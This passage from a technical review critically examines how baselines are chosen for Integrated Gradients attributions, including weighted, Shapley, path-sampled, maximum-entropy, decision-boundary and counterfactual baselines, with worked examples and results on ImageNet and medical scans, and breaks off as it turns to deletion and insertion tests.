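Yang and colleagues propose an alternative, Local Path Integration, which is EG with a smaller set of baselines. They run the network on the training images and group images with similar outputs into clusters, nine for one network and seven for the other. To explain a photograph, they find its cluster, divide that cluster into subclusters, and use the image nearest the centre of each subcluster as a baseline. Baselines from larger subclusters get more weight.

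Yang and colleagues base their theoretical argument on a piecewise linear function. It equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both exceed 1, and 0 otherwise. With a zero baseline, IG gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 2.5 and 3.5 at the input (1.5, 1.5), and scores of 10 and 6 at (4, 4). They call this misleading because x₁ has three times the weight of x₂ at both inputs. They want attributions to satisfy Srinivas and Fleuret's weak dependence condition, which requires them to depend only on which linear piece contains the input. They argue that a baseline in the same piece as the input gives scores in the ratio 3 to 1.

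That is true only if the baseline differs from the input by the same amount in both features. At (1.5, 1.5), the baseline (1.1, 1.1) gives attributions of 1.2 and 0.4, the intended ratio of 3 to 1. The baseline (1.1, 1.4) lies in the same piece but gives 1.2 and 0.1, a ratio of 12 to 1. The proof omits the difference term (input minus baseline), which causes this discrepancy.

Weak dependence is also a questionable aim for explaining a single prediction. It would give (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4) the same attributions, although their outputs are 6 and 16. The constant-shift baseline similarly gave every input to a linear model the same scores.

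The local baselines may still be useful because they change the comparison. A goldfinch would probably share a cluster with other birds, many of them photographed among leaves, so the leaves would be typical of the baselines and get less credit. The resulting map may look better, but it explains why the network predicted "goldfinch" rather than something similar. EG with all the training data compares the goldfinch with everything from whales to microscopes. Less credit for the leaves therefore doesn't prove that EG gave them too much.

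### Weighting the baselines

EG gives equal weight to every baseline it draws. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that some baselines explain a given input better than others and should get more weight. Its method computes an IG map from each baseline and takes a weighted average of the maps.

The weights come from a masking test. For each baseline, the software ranks the pixels by their IG scores, masks them from the highest score down, and counts how many it must mask to halve the model's output. This count is the fitness score D, and the baseline's weight is proportional to 1/D. If three baselines need 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 masked pixels, their weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The weighted attributions add up to f(x) minus the weighted average of the model's outputs on the baselines.

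The masking test needs a "neutral" value to replace the masked pixels. If this value is black, masking a black pixel changes nothing, so when a map ranks black pixels highly, the test has to mask more pixels to halve the output. A black baseline gives black pixels a score of zero, so the test masks them only after every pixel with a positive score. The test can therefore favor a baseline because it matches the neutral value, and even because it can't assign importance to pixels of that value. Users who adopt the method to avoid choosing a baseline still have to choose a neutral value.

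Tran and colleagues used six baselines: a black image, a white one, the median colour of the photograph, the average colour of its corners and two images of uniform noise. In a linear model, weights of, say, 0.7 for black and 0.3 for white give the same result as IG from a uniform dark grey, so pixels of that grey score zero. The shade that scores zero changes from one photograph to the next because the weights do.

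They also prove that their weights help if baselines with better fitness scores produce maps with higher relevance on average. A map's relevance is the share of its positive attribution that falls on the truly relevant features. If the three baselines above have relevances of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the average is 0.5 with equal weights and 0.54 with the fitness weights. The general proof uses Chebyshev's sum inequality, by which pairing larger weights with larger values never lowers the average. The proof covers weights averaged over many inputs, not the weights for each photograph.

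The mathematics is sound, but the result follows largely from assuming that the fitness score identifies the better baselines. Tran and colleagues tested this assumption on seven networks, using the outline of the labelled object as a proxy for the relevant features. Relevance tended to fall as fitness got worse. But this test has the same weakness as the bounding-box tests, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove causal relevance.

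On the same seven networks, the weighting reduced the average area under the deletion curve from 0.0575 to 0.0428 (lower is better). The deletion test and the fitness score both mask the top-ranked pixels and measure the drop in output, so this gain is weaker evidence than it looks. Overlap with the object's outline, which doesn't enter the weights directly, rose from 0.407 to 0.455. The comparison method was EG with the same six baselines, so the results don't show whether weighting would beat an average over training images. Weighting also took 3.45 seconds per image, against 0.60 for equal weights, so EG could average about 34 baselines in the time weighting takes for six.

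### Baselines built from coalitions

Sundararajan and Najmi define a Shapley-value method, Random Baseline Shapley, that averages Baseline Shapley scores over baselines drawn from a distribution D. In an additive model, it gives the same scores as EG.

Shapley Integrated Gradients, described in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), starts with a default image x', such as a black one. It divides the photograph into patches, copies a random selection of them into the default image, and uses the resulting hybrid as a baseline for IG. The copied patches correspond to a coalition in game theory, the players who have already joined when another player arrives. The method averages the IG scores over many hybrids.

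A Shapley value gives equal total weight to every coalition size, from no players to all but one. There are far more coalitions of medium size, so each of them gets less weight. Liu and colleagues propose drawing coalitions in proportion to these weights and then averaging the results with equal weight. They call this proportional sampling and prove that it gives an unbiased estimate of the Shapley value.

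The proof assumes that each draw measures exactly how much one player adds to the coalition, but IG from a hybrid divides the remaining change in output among all the missing patches at once. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂, the input is (1, 1), and the default is (0, 0). The empty coalition gives the baseline (0, 0), and each feature scores 1. A coalition of one gives the baseline (1, 0) or (0, 1). The feature already present scores 0 and the missing one scores 1, so each feature averages 1/2. With equal weight on the two coalition sizes, the method gives each feature 3/4, while its Shapley value is 1.

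For a linear model with n players, the same calculation multiplies every Shapley value by (n + 1)/(2n), which is close to half when n is large. The features keep their relative shares, and Liu and colleagues say they are interested in relative values. They also acknowledge that IG only approximates a player's contribution. The method as a whole is not an unbiased estimator of the Shapley value, even for a linear model.

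Their printed algorithm also does not match the proof. It sets the probability of drawing each coalition size to the weight of a single coalition of that size, ignoring how many such coalitions there are. With nine patches, about 84% of the hybrids would contain either no copied patches or eight, instead of the correct 22%. Half of that 84% would be the default image itself.

This may be why the method made little difference on photographs. On 500 ImageNet photographs, Liu and colleagues found that removing its top-ranked pixels had about the same effect as removing those ranked highest using the zero and average baselines. But in a small maze problem where the exact Shapley values were known, the method ranked the players more accurately than IG with random, zero or average baselines.

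The default image x' affects the scores however the hybrids are sampled. A pixel that has the same value in the photograph and in x' keeps that value in every hybrid, so it always scores zero. With a black default, the killer whale's black skin scores zero no matter how many hybrids the software draws.

### Baselines on the line to the input

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, choose baselines on the straight line between an initial baseline x' and the input. They draw a number s between 0 and 1, start IG from

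b(s) = x' + s(x − x')

and average the scores over s. If x' is black, the baselines are darkened copies of the photograph.

Their equivalence theorem shows that this needs no random sampling. Let G(α) be the probability that s is at most α. Then

PSIGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ G(α) × ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x' + α(x − x') ) dα

The proof compares IG from b(s) with IG from x'. Starting at b(s) multiplies the difference term by 1 − s, but it also restricts the path to the last 1 − s of the line, which introduces a factor of 1/(1 − s). These factors cancel, leaving the part of the original integral from α = s to α = 1. A gradient at position α therefore counts only when s is below α, which happens with probability G(α). If s is uniform, G(α) = α, so the weight on gradients rises from almost zero near x' to nearly full near the input.

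An evenly spaced sum can approximate this integral with the same amount of computation as ordinary IG. Kamalov and colleagues point out that for smooth models, the sum's error shrinks in proportion to 1/m with m steps, whereas the error of random sampling shrinks as 1/√m.

As with EG, completeness now means that the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output on the baselines b(s), not f(x) − f(x'). For the saturating function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, with x' = 0 and uniform s, the average output on the line is 3/4, so the score is 1/4, while IG gives 1.

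Kamalov and colleagues also prove that the method reduces variance. They model the gradient along the path as a smooth signal plus white noise, meaning random fluctuations that are independent from point to point. The variance of the score is then the variance under IG multiplied by the integral of G(α)². For uniform s this factor is

∫₀¹ α² dα = 1/3

They confirmed the calculation by adding artificial noise to the gradients of three small functions, each with three variables, and finding ratios between 0.33 and 0.34. The experiment does not show that gradients in a deep network behave like white noise.

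A lower variance is also less of an advantage if the score shrinks with it. For a linear model, the gradient is a constant wᵢ, and uniform sampling gives

PSIGᵢ(x) = wᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ α dα = ½ wᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ)

The score is half the IG score, so its square falls to 1/4 of the original, while the variance falls only to 1/3. The ratio of squared score to variance is therefore 3/4 of what it was, which makes the score noisier relative to its size. Computing ordinary IG and dividing by 2 would give the same scores with less noise, because it reduces the variance to 1/4.

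No other distribution of s would improve the ratio for a linear model, because the square of the average of G never exceeds the average of G². A nonlinear model could benefit if its informative gradients lay near the input. In the Inception V4 example they lay near the baseline, where this method weights them least. The saturating function has the same problem, and its score falls to 1/4 of the IG score, so the ratio falls to 3/16.

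The difference term xᵢ − x'ᵢ also remains in the formula. A pixel that matches the initial baseline matches every baseline on the line, so its score is zero for any choice of G.

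## Baselines fitted to the model or to the input

Most of the baselines so far do not depend on the model. A user can pick a black image or a random training photograph without running the network, so the network may give that image a high score for some class. Several researchers have instead searched for an input for which a particular model scores all classes equally. Others fit the baseline to the input being explained, for example by generating a healthy version of a patient's scan.

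### The maximum-entropy baseline

*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022) points out that a baseline can be uninformative to people, to the model, or relative to the data. A black image looks empty to people, but a network trained to tell black images from white ones would classify it with high confidence.

Tan measures how undecided a model is by the entropy of its prediction. A classifier first computes one score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities p₁, ..., p_C that add up to 1. The entropy is

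H(p) = −Σ p_c log p_c

and the baseline is the input that maximises it:

x' = argmax H( softmax( f(x) ) )

Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely. With two classes, it is 0.69 for a 50/50 prediction and 0.33 for a 90/10 prediction. The software finds x' by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing the pixels in the direction that raises the entropy. One search per model is enough, because the result does not depend on the photograph. Tan also uses a simpler version in which every pixel has the same value, so the search is over a single number.

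Tan tested the simpler version on synthetic tabular data in which only some features determined the label. A two-layer network learned each dataset perfectly, and Tan took the correct attribution to be 1 for the relevant features and 0 for the others. IG came closest to this answer when the constant baseline was near the value with the highest entropy. Baselines of zero, black, white and random values did clearly worse.

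The main results, however, are for an input whose features are all 0. Every feature of that input is the same distance from a constant baseline b, so the test cannot detect whether such a baseline gives features extra credit for being farther from it. The zero baseline equals the input, so it gives every feature a score of zero and must fail the test. Tan reports consistent results for the other possible inputs.

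Because the correct attribution for handwritten digits is unknown, Tan combined the maps of several explanation methods into a reference map and checked which constant baseline brought IG closest to it on 100 digits. For two of four networks, the best baselines almost coincided with the entropy maximum. For the other two, the maximum was far from zero, and the best baselines shifted in the same direction but did not quite match it. Zero may often work because the maximum of some networks happens to lie near it. However, an IG map that agrees with other methods may share their errors.

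Tan also considers a test in which someone adds a constant to every pixel and adjusts the network's first layer to cancel the change. The model's predictions stay the same, so the attributions should too. A fixed zero baseline fails because its distance from the input has changed, while the maximum-entropy baseline moves with the data and passes. If the added amount varies from pixel to pixel, a constant baseline fails because it can't follow the shift, but an unrestricted maximum-entropy baseline should pass, provided the search finds the matching solution. This is because, for any shift s, if the new model g satisfies g(x + s) = f(x), then every maximum-entropy input x' of f becomes a maximum-entropy input x' + s of g, and IG gives the same scores. Tan, however, says that every baseline fails this version of the test.

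### Neutral inputs are not unique

The search may not find the matching solution, because there are usually many. Making C classes equally likely means making C logits equal, which takes C − 1 equations. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and making 1,000 classes equally likely imposes only 999 equations on them. If these equations have a solution, they normally have a family of solutions with about 149,500 dimensions.

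A two-feature model shows what this does to the scores. Let the features range from 0 to 1, and let the model's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of its two classes, be

z = x₁ + x₂ − 1

The model gives both classes equal probability when z = 0, so every point (a, 1 − a) maximises the entropy of the prediction. For the input (1, 1), where z = 1, IG on the log-odds with baseline (a, 1 − a) gives the two features scores of 1 − a and a.

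| Maximum-entropy baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The product x₁x₂ had the same kind of ambiguity, but its features interact. This model is a plain sum of two features with the same weight and value, and the choice of neutral baseline can still give either one all the credit. This is possible because neutrality fixes only the total of the scores, not how that total is divided between the features.

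If the baseline must be constant, the choice here is (1/2, 1/2), but Integrated Gradients then gives zero attribution to any pixel of that shade. Without that requirement, gradient ascent may produce an image whose patterns happen to balance the network's outputs, like the imperceptibly altered microscope image that scores zero for "elephant".

### Neutral by decision or by training

The threshold at which the user's decision changes is sometimes a more natural point of comparison than an even prediction. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) proposes a baseline for multilayer perceptrons (networks of fully connected layers) at which the model's output equals that threshold. Suppose a bank refuses loans to applicants whose predicted risk of default exceeds 20%. The baseline is an applicant with a predicted risk of exactly 20%. If a refused applicant's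 predicted risk is 35%, the scores add up to 15 percentage points and explain why the applicant was refused.

This makes the total easy to interpret, but many different applicants have a risk of 20%, so the condition does not determine a single baseline. Even for a single layer, it gives one equation with one unknown per feature. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* adds that the procedure inverts only a single-layer perceptron and includes no computationally practical algorithm for deeper networks.

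Researchers who trained a classifier on molecules approached the problem from the other side. They chose the baseline first, a molecule with all its features set to zero, and included it in the training data with the label 0 half the time and 1 the other half. If p is the predicted probability of label 1, the usual training loss on this molecule is

−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.5, so the model learned to predict 0.5 for it.

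Here the baseline is unique because the researchers picked it. But the same training would also make an all-ones molecule neutral, so a prediction of 0.5 doesn't justify choosing zeros. The training also constrains the model at only one point, so the gradients along the path to a real molecule can still take many forms. Any feature that a real molecule lacks still scores zero. The method can't explain a finished model, because using it requires retraining, and the explanations then describe the new model.

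### An image without activations

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, look for an image that contains none of the features a network has learned. They designed it to fill in the missing pixels in deletion and insertion tests, after finding that the choice of fill can change which attribution method scores best.

The last layer of an image classifier receives a list of activations, which record how strongly various learned features are present, and converts them into logits. Picard and colleagues search for an image that makes all these activations zero. They treat the image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude, which sets its strength, and a phase, which sets its position. The magnitudes r stay fixed at those of the average image in the dataset, and the search changes only the phases φ:

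φ* = argmin ‖ h( F⁻¹( r e^{iφ} ) ) ‖²

F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns the waves back into an image, and h is the network without its last layer. Fixing the magnitudes gives the image the same mix of coarse and fine detail as a typical photograph, which should keep it closer to the training data.

Zero activations do not guarantee a neutral prediction. The last layer multiplies the activations by its weights and adds a bias for each class, so when the activations are zero, the logits equal the biases. With three classes and biases of 1, 0 and 0, the predicted probabilities are 58%, 21% and 21%. Picard and colleagues say that a baseline should give all classes almost equal logits, but their image does so only if the biases are almost equal.

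The image isn't unique either. Many networks end with ReLU units, which output zero for every negative input. If an image makes all those inputs clearly negative, changing its phases slightly leaves the activations at zero. The search can also stop at a local optimum, as Picard and colleagues acknowledge.

They also state, without proof, that no baseline can carry zero information for every model, since each model learns its own features. This is easy to prove if "every model" includes any function one could write down, because for any proposed image, one can build a classifier whose only feature is similarity to that image. For networks that people actually train, the claim remains empirical. The images that Picard and colleagues generated vary greatly from one network to the next, but if each network has many such images, two networks could still have one in common.

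### The nearest point on the decision boundary

One way to choose among neutral inputs is to take the one closest to the input x. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* recommends this for models with two classes. Its optimal baseline is the closest point to x that lies within the training distribution and on the decision boundary, where both classes have a probability of 0.5. A path from a more distant boundary point may cross the boundary again before reaching x, and the average gradient would then include the effects of a different part of the boundary.

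This rule usually selects a single point, though an input midway between two stretches of boundary has two. For a linear model with log-odds z and weights w, a short calculation gives the baseline and the scores. The shortest route to the boundary runs along w, so

x' = x − (z / ‖w‖²) w

IGᵢ(x) = wᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) = z × wᵢ² / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. For z = 2x₁ − x₂, the first feature always gets 4/5 of the log-odds and the second always gets 1/5. The input (10, 0) has scores of 16 and 4, and (0, 10) has scores of −8 and −2. Adding a constant to every feature had a similar effect, except that here the scores do add up to the whole output. The input affects only the total, and each feature's share comes from the weights.

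All the scores have the same sign as z. The guidelines present this as an advantage. In their experiments, the nearest baseline gave only positive scores for the predicted class, while more distant boundary points gave mixed signs. But when all the scores share a sign, the sign doesn't show whether a higher value of a feature helps or hurts, so the guidelines recommend inspecting the difference term and the average gradient separately. In a nonlinear model, the scores may not all be positive, because the gradient can change direction between the boundary and the input.

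Which point is nearest also depends on the units. Measuring x₂ in a unit ten times smaller makes its values ten times larger and changes its weight from −1 to −0.1. Its share of the log-odds then drops from 20% to about 0.25%, although the model makes the same predictions.

To find a boundary point, the software starts at the input and draws a random training example from the class that currently has the lower probability. It moves towards that example by a fraction of the distance equal to |p − 0.5|, where p is the model's output, and repeats this until p reaches 0.5. An input with p = 0.9 therefore first moves 40% of the way. The user runs the search many times and keeps the boundary point closest to the input.

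The paper claims to prove that this search always ends on the boundary, but it shows only that the search can't stand still unless p = 0.5, not that it reaches such a point. To prevent endless loops, the algorithm also multiplies step k by γᵏ, with γ at most 1. One counterexample has γ = 1/2, a single target example, and a boundary 80% of the way to it, with p close to 1 until the boundary. The steps cover about 1/2 of the remaining distance, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, so the search never gets past about 71% of the way to the target.

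In the experiments, the search reached the boundary. On data with two features, the points it found lay on the boundary that an exact method computed. All the data were synthetic, and the largest example used simulated brain images of 5,290 pixels, of which 53 were informative.

### Choosing a neutral prediction instead

Martino and Tschiatschek's method, Fisher–Rao Integrated Gradients (FRInGe), fixes the prediction at which the path should end and then searches for an image that produces it. The target prediction gives each of the C classes a probability of 1/C.

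FRInGe first plans a route from the model's prediction for x to the even prediction. Because probabilities add up to 1, their square roots are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1. FRInGe follows the shortest arc between the points for the two predictions, then squares the coordinates to get probabilities again. On a route from 90–10 to 50–50, the halfway prediction is about 72–28. FRInGe then changes the photograph step by step so that the model's predictions follow this route. At each step, it multiplies the gradient of the class score by the change in the pixels. The attributions are the sums of these products, with the sign reversed because the path leads away from the photograph.

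For a given x, the even prediction and the route to it are unique, but the final image is not. In an appendix example, a simplified version of FRInGe made the prediction for a photograph considerably more even while the intermediate images still looked like the original. An image that is neutral to the network can evidently look almost identical to a picture of the object. FRInGe discourages such solutions by penalising rough changes and rough images, and these penalties help determine which neutral image it approaches.

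For a linear model with two classes, FRInGe without these penalties moves the input straight along w. If the input reaches equal probabilities for the two classes, it ends at the nearest point on the decision boundary, and each feature again gets a share of wᵢ²/‖w‖².

On deep networks, this method may not reach an even prediction. Martino and Tschiatschek limit how far the image can move in one step, which makes the sum of gradients more accurate but tends to leave the final prediction further from even. Even without this limit, the entropy of ResNet-50's prediction for the final image was on average 2.4 below the maximum, which is 6.9 for 1,000 classes. That is equivalent to a prediction spread evenly over 88 classes. For ResNet-18 the shortfall was 0.15, equivalent to about 860 classes. By completeness, the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for x and for the final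 image, whether or not that image is neutral.

FRInGe did best among eleven methods on five of six ImageNet networks in an insertion test that accounts for the size of the scores. Blur IG did best in the ordinary insertion and deletion tests, perhaps because those tests also blurred the images. An explanation for ResNet-18 took 55 seconds with FRInGe and 3 seconds with IG. A variant that needs less computation combines all classes except the one being explained.

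### Leaving the output out of it

In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) argue that a baseline need not be neutral. They work with DETR, a network that finds objects in a picture and outputs a class and box coordinates for each. DETR produces boxes and class probabilities even for a black image. The natural zero for a coordinate is the corner of the picture, and it is nearly impossible to find an image that puts every output at its own zero. Cui and Fan therefore call the 2017 paper's rule that a baseline should score near zero a mistake, which they say went unnoticed because the softmax in image classifiers makes low scores easy to get.

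Under their rule, the baseline depends only on the input. A user may choose any image x' as the baseline, and the scores then explain f(x) − f(x') in terms of x − x'. They recommend an all-zero image for most purposes, arguing that people and models both understand pictures through pixel values whose implicit starting point is 0.

This avoids non-unique solutions because there is no equation to solve. It also accurately describes what IG computes for any baseline. The argument for a baseline of zeros is weaker because it assumes that 0 represents the same thing for every network, and preprocessing alone can change what 0 represents.

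Cui and Fan judge attributions by their attribution error, the gap between the sum of the scores and f(x) − f(x'). On 1,194 images, IG applied to a late layer of DETR had an error of 0.029 for class probabilities, compared with 0.98 for ODAM, which they analyse as IG with a single step. Attribution error measures how accurately the software computes the integral, not whether the baseline is suitable.

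### Counterfactual baselines

A counterfactual baseline is a realistic variant of the input without the evidence for the predicted class. *GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2021) creates one with a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates images while another tries to tell them from real ones. The classifier being explained also guides the generator's training. The user chooses another class, and the generator turns the input image into a similar-looking member of it. This baseline favours the chosen class by design, so the attributions explain why the classifier predicted, say, "goldfinch" rather than "bunting".

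In medicine, the obvious baseline for a diseased scan is a healthy one. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, note that some diseases appear as the absence of a normal signal. Manometry records pressure along the oesophagus, and in some patients the normal waves of pressure are absent. A baseline of zeros nearly matches the low values in those regions, so they get almost no attribution, although they are the evidence for the disease.

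Geiger and colleagues define two kinds of missingness. A baseline x' has basic missingness for a class if the model's output C(x') for that class is close to 0. It has semantic missingness if it is also a plausible medical image and its distance from the input x, ‖x' − x‖, is small.

The definition gives no threshold for "small" and no test for "plausible". Its first condition is also ambiguous. If C is a probability, a healthy scan should score close to 0. If C is a single logit for "diseased", 0 means a probability of 50%, and a convincingly healthy scan should score far below 0. The definition would then describe a borderline scan, much like the nearest point on the decision boundary.

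They generate healthy versions in two ways:

- A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the scan into a short code. The software adjusts the code until the classifier leans towards "healthy", and then decodes it into an image.
- A diffusion model adds noise to the scan and removes it again, steering the result towards the healthy class. It does not consult the classifier, so it can't simply find changes that fool it.

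Both methods can also produce 50 healthy versions of the same scan, over which expected gradients (EG) averages the scores.

### What the two propositions prove

Geiger and colleagues define a perfect counterfactual CF* as a baseline with a neutral prediction that differs from x only in a minimal set S of features, those causally responsible for the prediction. Their first proposition is that, with this baseline, every feature outside S scores zero and the scores inside S add up to C(x) − C(CF*).

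The one-line proof is that the difference term is zero outside S, and completeness gives the sum. But the same argument works for any baseline if S is the set of features where the baseline differs from the input. This is why the killer whale's black skin gets zero attribution with a black baseline. The zeros in the proposition are correct because the definition of CF* already assumes that S contains the right features.

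That assumption does not determine a unique attribution. In the model z = x₁ + x₂ − 1 with input (1, 1), changing either x₁ or x₂ alone to 0 makes the prediction neutral. The baselines (0, 1) and (1, 0) therefore both meet the definition of a perfect counterfactual, but the first assigns all the credit to x₁ and the second assigns it all to x₂.

Geiger and colleagues also describe S as the features in which the patient's scan differs from a healthy one. The two descriptions of S agree only if the classifier relies on the disease itself. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a drain into the chest, and a classifier might learn to recognise the drain. If a healthy version of the scan keeps the drain, the drain's pixels score zero even though they are the reason for the prediction.

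Picard and colleagues raise a similar objection to any filler generated from the image itself. Their example is a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow around them. A generative model that replaces part of the background will fill it with more snow, so the evidence the classifier uses stays in the image.

The second proposition concerns imperfect counterfactuals. For any baseline b,

‖ IG(x; b) − IG(x; CF*) ‖ ≤ ( (L/2) ‖x − CF*‖ + G ) × ‖b − CF*‖

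The inequality holds if no entry of the gradient exceeds G in size, and if the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. To derive it, write ḡ(b) for the average gradient on the path from b, and split the difference between the two sets of scores, multiplying feature by feature:

(CF* − b) × ḡ(b) + (x − CF*) × ( ḡ(b) − ḡ(CF*) )

The first part is at most G × ‖b − CF*‖. For the second, the two paths start ‖b − CF*‖ apart and meet at x, so their average separation is half that, which gives the factor L/2.

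From this, Geiger and colleagues conclude only that a baseline closer to CF* has a smaller upper bound on its error. A smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller error. For example, suppose f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and the input is (1, 0). The perfect counterfactual, (0, 0), gives scores of 1 and 0, and the bound is the baseline's distance from (0, 0).

| Baseline | Upper bound on the error | Scores | Actual error |
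|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 10) | 10 | 1 and 0 | 0 |

The distant baseline gives exactly the right scores because it differs only in a feature that the model ignores. Pixel distance weights all pixels equally, but errors in the scores depend on how the model uses each pixel.

The proposition proves that IG is stable, at least for a smooth model, so a generated scan that is slightly wrong everywhere can make the scores only slightly wrong. The gradients of a ReLU network jump, so no finite L covers the jumps. The inequality would also hold with a black image in place of CF*, and would then show that baselines close to black give nearly the same scores as black. It therefore doesn't justify treating the healthy scan as the correct reference. The justification has to come from the question a doctor wants answered, which is often how this patient differs from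 a healthy one.

Geiger and colleagues also built artificial data for which they knew CF*. The attributions got steadily worse as they moved the baseline from CF* through the generated counterfactuals to all zeros. This shows that the error can follow the bound in practice, but for only one sequence of baselines.

### Results on medical images

The main experiments used manometry recordings, chest X-rays and brain MRI scans of patients with a disease, with masks marking the diseased region. In the table, PR-AUC measures how well the scores separate pixels inside the mask from those outside, and higher is better. "Outside" is the share of attribution that falls outside the mask, so lower is better. The blurred baseline uses σ = 20, and EG averages over 50 training images.

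| Baseline | Manometry PR-AUC | Outside | Chest X-ray PR-AUC | Outside | Brain MRI PR-AUC | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.19 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Ones | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Blurred | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Uniform noise | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| EG | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Diffusion counterfactual | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
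| EG over 50 of these | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| VAE counterfactual | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| EG over 50 of these | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

The counterfactuals did best overall, with the clearest gain on manometry, where the disease can look like missing signal. On chest X-rays, a baseline of ones matched the best PR-AUC, and the blurred baseline put slightly less attribution outside the mask than the VAE counterfactual did. The counterfactuals also did slightly better on a third measure, the mean squared difference between map and mask. Its best value on chest X-rays was 0.0131 with a counterfactual and 0.0133 with the blurred baseline.

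Most of the attribution still fell outside the mask in every row. For chest X-rays, the lowest share outside the mask was 85%, compared with 92% for the zero baseline.

A second comparison included simpler ways of using healthy scans and three related methods. Latent Integrated Gradients (LIG) computes scores inside an image generator instead of on the scan. Guided IG and IG² change the path, and IG² also derives its own baseline.

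| Method | Manometry PR-AUC | Outside | Chest X-ray PR-AUC | Outside | Brain MRI PR-AUC | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan minus VAE counterfactual | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| Scan minus diffusion counterfactual | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| IG from the average healthy scan | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| IG from a random healthy scan | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
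| EG over 50 healthy scans | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| LIG | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Guided IG | 0.19 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| IG² | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.91 |

As baselines, scans of other healthy people did worse than a healthy version of the patient's own scan. This is the best evidence that fitting the baseline to the input helps, because both baselines show a healthy state but only the second keeps the patient's anatomy.

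The first two rows help show how much of these results comes from the classifier's gradients rather than the difference term. The generators mostly change the diseased region, so the difference term alone would push the scores into the mask, even if the classifier relied on other regions. Subtracting the counterfactual from the scan, which uses only the difference term, did much worse than IG on chest X-rays and brain scans, so the gradients contribute a good deal there. On manometry, subtraction achieved a PR-AUC of 0.33, slightly higher than any version of IG, though it put far more attribution outside the mask.

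Geiger and colleagues also checked whether removing high-scoring pixels is a fair test on these scans. They took the map from the zero baseline and deleted all attribution outside the mask. If the classifier relied only on the diseased region, removing pixels in the order of this map should have lowered its confidence quickly, but it did not do so on any of the three datasets. They suggest that the altered scans may have been too unlike the training data for the test to work, or that the classifier may use information outside the mask. If the classifier does use such information, the overlap measures would count some correct attributions as errors.

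## How baselines are tested, and what the tests found

Most comparisons of baselines rely on removing pixels, because there are no true scores to check against. If a map ranks the right pixels highest, removing them should lower the model's output quickly. Geiger and colleagues found that this reasoning can fail on medical scans. It also has problems on photographs, because the software can only remove a pixel by giving it another value.

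### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test ranks the pixels by score and replaces them one at a time, highest first, with a filler value such as black, until the whole image is filler. The network runs again after each replacement, and its outputs form a curve. According to *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025), a smaller area under this curve means the explanation was better at finding the relevant pixels. An insertion test starts from an image of pure filler and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

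Both tests depend only on how the scores rank the pixels. Scores of 10, 1 and 0 give the same result as scores of 3, 2 and 1, so neither test measures whether the scores have the right size.

The area under the curve also doesn't show the curve's shape. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reports deletion tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 in which each removed pixel was painted over to match its surroundings. The curve for Integrated Gradients (IG) fell by far the fastest at first but then levelled off. A fast early drop can mean that the first few changes fooled the network, as an adversarial example does, rather than removing the object.

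### The filler is a baseline too

The filler, like the baseline in IG, represents a missing pixel. Researchers therefore can't compare baselines without first choosing one for the test itself.

A small example shows how much this choice matters. The linear model f = −3x₁ + 4x₂ + x₃ outputs 3 for an image of three pixels with values 0, 0.5 and 1. IG gives the pixels scores of 0, 2 and 1 with a black baseline (all zeros), and 3, −2 and 0 with a white baseline (all ones). The two maps rank the pixels in opposite orders. The table shows the output after each deletion.

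| Baseline of the map | Order of deletion | Outputs with black filler | Outputs with white filler |
|---|---|---|---|
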